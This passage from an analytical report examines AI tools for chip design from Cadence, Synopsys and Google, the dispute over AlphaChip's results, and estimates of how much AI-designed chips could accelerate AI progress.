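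InnoStack, announced in April, is much closer to Cerebrus. It covers the flow from synthesis to signoff, and Cadence's *Reimagining Chip Design* (2026) describes agents that tune constraints, floorplans and PPA goals in many parallel experiments. At launch, only development partners had access to it. By October, the Japanese chip designer Socionext was applying InnoStack to a large 3-nanometre chip. Design & Reuse's *Socionext Expands Agentic AI to Advanced, Large-Scale SoC Physical Design* quotes Socionext's president as expecting productivity gains of up to five times, but the work is still under way.

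In late October, Cadence added Maestro, a set of AI models trained for chip design. EDA tools check the models' work, and the results feed back into training. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio* reports early results of up to 30% better quality and five times greater token efficiency than a general-purpose language model (tokens are the units of text such models process). This comparison doesn't show whether Maestro would beat Cerebrus or an engineer. The article also doesn't define "quality", so the 30% can't be read as 30% less power. According to Downing (2026) in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, customers will be able to train the models further on their own designs, and selected customers get early access this quarter.

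Synopsys calls its agent technology AgentEngineer. In July, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an agent that plans and runs chip verification, claiming that it delivers validated RTL up to 50 times faster than "traditional verification workflows". Synopsys did not describe the design or team used in the comparison. A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced a second group of agents, including one that uses Fusion Compiler to tune and finish layouts. That agent is the direct counterpart of InnoStack. Synopsys reports only "improved QoR" (quality of results) for it, without a number.

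Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, notes that Cadence claimed a speed-up of more than 40 times for ChipStack shortly before Synopsys claimed 50 times. Burke, an analyst whose firm works with technology companies, says the next things to watch for are named customers and audited baselines. Verification is an obvious target for both vendors. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that it takes 65% of design time, compared with 30% for the implementation work that Cerebrus and DSO.ai speed up.

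### Will agents replace the tuners?

An agent can use a flow tuner as it would any other tool, by setting the goal, starting the search, and reading the results. Or it can choose the settings itself, which makes a separate tuner unnecessary. According to I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*, ChipStack integrates with Cerebrus, which fits the first arrangement. InnoStack's launch post describes almost exactly the search that Cerebrus performs, but it does not mention Cerebrus and says the agents call Cadence's design tools directly. InnoStack might contain Cerebrus, call it when needed, or do without it.

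The open study *ORFS-agent* (2025) tested the second arrangement, using a language model to choose the next settings for OpenROAD, a free design flow, based on the results of earlier runs. It compared this agent with AutoTuner's Bayesian optimization on the same public circuits and two manufacturing processes. The agent improved wire length and effective clock period (the shortest period at which the slowest path still arrives on time) by more than 13% in the best cases, with 40% fewer runs than AutoTuner.

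Reducing the number of runs matters more than clever planning, because an agent's trial takes as many hours of synthesis, placement and routing as any other optimizer's. A language model has an advantage because it can use the meaning of a setting before trying it, while a conventional optimizer starts with only a name and a range. Tests on public circuits may exaggerate that advantage, since those circuits could have been described in the model's training data. However, language models have improved a great deal since the study. The study does not compare an agent with Cerebrus or DSO.ai on a commercial design.

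Tuning may also move into the design tools themselves. A newer version of Fusion Compiler adapts its own flow, and Synopsys reports that it achieved up to 7% lower power and 2% less area with five computing resources, fewer than a typical Cerebrus search needs.

### How much do these products earn?

Cadence's revenue was $1.633 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier, and the company expects 21% growth for the full year. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results* lists growth of 20% in core EDA, 24% in licensed circuit designs and 30% in system design and analysis. It also mentions more than 100 customer engagements for the agents, but gives no revenue for them or for Cerebrus.

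A record quarter for the hardware Cadence sells for testing chip designs also contributed to the growth, as did the engineering software business it bought from Hexagon in February. Kundojjala and colleagues put that business's annual revenue at $150 million to $200 million, so ten months of it would provide roughly an eighth of the $1.1 billion Cadence expects to add this year. The chief financial officer credited "AI-driven designs", which could equally mean customers designing AI chips or customers using AI to design chips.

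Synopsys has said that AI features raise the value of a renewed contract by about 20%. If Cadence achieved the same on three-year contracts, with a third of customers renewing each year, AI features would add about 7% a year to its software revenue. That is probably too high for 2026, because Cadence has prioritized wide adoption of Cerebrus over charging more for it, and expects to need two rounds of renewals before customers pay full price for its agents. In October, analysts pressed Cadence on how much of its growth comes from agents rather than hardware (Hsiao, 2026, *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI*, DIGITIMES).

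## Do AI-designed chips speed up AI progress?

The argument that AI-designed chips speed up AI progress is based on a loop in which AI improves chip design, better chips give more computing power, more computing power gives better AI, and better AI improves chip design again. Cutress described an early version in 2021, when Google was using AI tools to design the chips that would run its AI.

The evidence is strongest for the step from computing power to better AI, and weakest for the step from better AI to better design tools. Cerebrus is part of the step in which AI improves chip design, but the cases above mostly involve processor cores, microcontrollers and graphics blocks, so they provide little direct evidence about the AI accelerators used in data centres.

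### What a better chip is worth

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a 10% gain from better layout is worth about three months of progress:

ln(1.10) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 0.24 years ≈ 2.9 months

The confidence interval gives a range of 2.3 to 3.7 months. The calculation assumes the whole chip gets 10% faster and the price stays the same, and both assumptions are generous. Cerebrus results are for single blocks. If the tuned blocks used 40% of a chip's power and each saved 5%, the chip would save only 2%. If designers could turn all of that saving into 2% more speed, the speedup would be worth about 18 days.

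A chip company can also keep the gain by raising its prices. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e gives more than twice as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while most other buyers also pay NVIDIA's margin.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training with more computing power and data has consistently improved AI performance. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies achieved this by buying more chips, using better ones, and training for longer. Measured in doublings, a 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar accounts for only about a quarter of that growth. A 10% increase in computing power equals about three weeks of growth at the fivefold rate.

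### One gain or faster growth?

A better layout puts a chip ahead of the trend but doesn't increase the trend's rate of improvement. Suppose chips improve by 49% a year and a new generation arrives every two years, so each generation is 2.22 times as good as the last. The table compares three cases that start from the same chip.

| Generation | No tuning | Tuning adds 10% to every generation | Tuning tools also improve by 10% each generation |
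|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Third | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.6 |

If tuning is equally good in every generation, each chip is 10% better than it would have been without it, but growth returns to 49% a year after the first generation. If the tuning tools also improve by 10% each generation, growth rises to 56% a year and stays there. For growth to keep accelerating, each generation of chips would have to help improve the tools by more than the previous generation did.

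Flow tuning can't keep speeding up AI progress for long. For a given circuit and set of tools, there is a best layout that Cerebrus can find, and the remaining gains shrink as the search approaches it. Further progress from AI-designed chips then requires better design tools or better circuits.

### AlphaChip and Google's AI chips

AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning system for placing macros, has the longest public record of any AI system in designing parts of AI chips. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, three generations of Google's AI accelerator. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the wire length of these layouts with that of layouts by Google's engineers, and Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's lead grew with each generation. Shorter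 wires usually improve speed and reduce power use, but we can't tell from wire length alone how much better the finished TPUs were.

Researchers outside Google have disputed whether AlphaChip beats older methods. Google said in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip could produce floorplans at least as good as human ones in under six hours. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method and presented its doubts at the ISPD conference in 2023. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had not run the method properly. The group then repeated and extended its tests in a peer-reviewed update, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; current version from late 2025).

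| Google's objection | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| No training on earlier chips | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Too little computing | 26 processes collecting experience, 8 GPUs | 256 processes, 8 GPUs (Google used 512 and 16) |
| Training stopped too early | Stopped early on several designs | Up to twice the recommended length |
| Outdated manufacturing processes | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added, including Google's public test circuit |

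The main comparison covered three designs in three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes on, produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases. Human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. The conventional macro placer in Innovus produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on one of the processor designs, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for the Innovus placer.

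Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human experts are still better than AlphaChip. That conclusion is too sweeping for annealing, because AlphaChip left less total negative slack in more than half of the cases. AlphaChip optimizes a score that combines estimated wire length, density and congestion. Their more damaging finding is that, among 30 good layouts of one design, this score had almost no correlation with total negative slack after routing.

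In a blind internal comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 wins to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties. Outsiders can't check these results because software licences prevent Google from publishing the details. *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the paper in 2024, adding a clarification. As of November 2025, however, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by an outside group.

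Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but much weaker evidence that AI-designed chips speed up AI progress. If simulated annealing, a method from 1983, can place macros about as well as AlphaChip, Google's TPUs may have gained little from the use of AI in particular.

AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that uses language models to write and improve code, works on the circuit itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system reported that it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The paper added that ordinary synthesis tools had independently found the same saving, so the edit may have made no difference to the finished chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that an AlphaEvolve circuit was going into the next generation of TPUs and that designers now use the agent regularly, but it gave no figure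 for the gain.

### Do better AI and faster chips improve the design tools?

Cerebrus's learning engine trains on each customer's own blocks, so better language models do not automatically improve the tool. Cheaper computing helps because the same budget then pays for more scenarios.

AI agents can also rewrite the design tools, which addresses the limit on flow tuning. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), agents edited the source code of VPR, an open place-and-route tool for FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture. One agent planned changes, others wrote and reviewed the code, and the system rebuilt and ran the whole tool to judge each version.

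The rewritten tool cut the delay of the slowest path by up to 6% compared with AutoTuner, which adjusted only settings but was allowed more runs. Many of the edits also helped on other designs. This is progress on the weakest part of the loop, though these are the best results from five test circuits. The overall score, which combines delay, wire length and running time, improved by at most 2.7% over the original tool.

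Faster chips can speed up design tools even without better AI. In 2026, Cadence announced versions of its tools that run on NVIDIA GPUs, with up to 80 times the throughput and up to 20 times lower power consumption. These include Innovus, so each Cerebrus scenario could take less time and energy to run. But those figures cover a wide range of products, and the announcement gives none for Innovus alone. Its most specific example is a solver for electromagnetic effects that runs up to five times faster, or costs a quarter as much for the same speed. Micron is adding the accelerated tools to its design work on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use.

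### What faster layout leaves unchanged

Faster layout also gets a chip finished sooner, but the effect on a whole project is modest. In the earlier example of a two-year project with six months of layout, a fivefold speed-up cuts the total by 20%, to 19.2 months, if no other work overlaps with layout. Even instant layout would save only 25%. These durations are realistic. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design time for leading-edge chips at 18 to 36 months, and Cutress reports that the best human layout can take six months or more.

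If new generations then arrived every 19.2 months instead of every 24, and each was still 2.22 times as good as the last, growth would rise from 49% to 65% a year. Layout alone is unlikely to achieve this. Much of the improvement between generations comes from new architectures and manufacturing processes, which have their own schedules. Companies also work on several generations at once, so a shorter project doesn't necessarily mean more frequent releases. More likely, a given chip would arrive up to five months earlier, which is another one-off gain.

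Verification takes more engineering work than design. *CadenceLIVE 2026* (Burke and Currier, 2026) cites a remark by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that verification can take 100 times the engineering effort of design. It also reports that a large cloud company told Cadence's chief executive, Anirudh Devgan, that each new version of its AI chip needs twice as many engineers. This anecdote suits Cadence, which sells automation. If it is typical, a tool that doubles each engineer's output only offsets the extra work of one new version, and some of the reported productivity gains will go into keeping up with the growing workload.

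Memory limits the benefit of a faster chip too. If a chip spends half its time waiting for data, a layout that makes the other half run 10% faster speeds up the whole job by only 4.8%. Connecting the chip to its memory means designing a package that holds several dies and stacks of up to 16 memory layers. Burke and Currier describe this work as still overwhelmingly manual, and by April 2026 Cadence had not released the agent it plans for this work.

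Better layout can get slightly more computing from the same manufacturing capacity and electricity. A 5% smaller die yields about 5% more chips per wafer, and using 10% less power for the same work allows 11% more computing at a site with a fixed power supply. But chip factories and power stations still have to be built, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

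### How strong could the loop become?

The best argument for a strong feedback loop is that AI will take over nearly all of chip design. If the other 18 months of work in the two-year project also went five times faster, the project would take 4.8 months instead of 24. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought make a broader version of this argument in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could accelerate its own progress by improving software, chip technology or chip production, though the two hardware loops would start more gradually. Cerebrus contributes to chip technology, but the number of chips still depends on production.

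Recent projects make it much more believable that other design stages can be automated. In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA. According to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the company projects 3.4 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The article also reports that models running on Redwood found improvements to its design, a small example of AI improving the hardware it runs on, but doesn't say how large the improvements were. The two weeks do not include manufacturing a chip, and a small accelerator is a much easier project than a data-centre processor.

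AI is also starting to design chip architectures. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that AI agents designed a processor called Frostbite with 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, it had 3.83 times the performance per watt. These results come from tests before manufacture, and an in-order core is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Even so, a new architecture offers far more room for improvement than a new layout of an existing one.

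Ricursive Intelligence's business plan is to speed up AI progress by using AI to design chips. Goldie and Mirhoseini, two of AlphaChip's creators, founded the company, which raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. NVIDIA's venture capital arm was among the investors, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Ricursive. Sequoia Capital, another investor, estimates that a 3-nanometre chip costs $600 million to $650 million to design and that labour makes up 50% to 70% of design costs. Automating half of that labour would cut design costs by 25% to 35%, before counting the cost of the AI. More companies could then afford chips built for their own models.

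Ricursive Intelligence has so far shown more progress in AI than in chips. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a language model that cost $32 million to develop, and the company says a variant of it runs its chip design platform. The model does well on a coding benchmark, but the announcement describes no chip and no improvement in a chip's design.

AI-designed chips may speed up AI progress only a little, because most of the growth in AI computing has other causes. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. Performance per dollar is growing 1.49 times a year, so spending must be growing roughly 1.7 times, which means that higher spending contributes more than better chips. Much of the improvement in the chips also comes from architecture and manufacturing. NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance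 per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, and a single 10% gain from layout is small by comparison.

A modest feedback loop could already exist without showing up in these figures. Performance per dollar barely rose from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. An increase in the underlying growth rate from 49% to 56% would be well within Epoch AI's margin of error, and detecting it would take several more chip generations.
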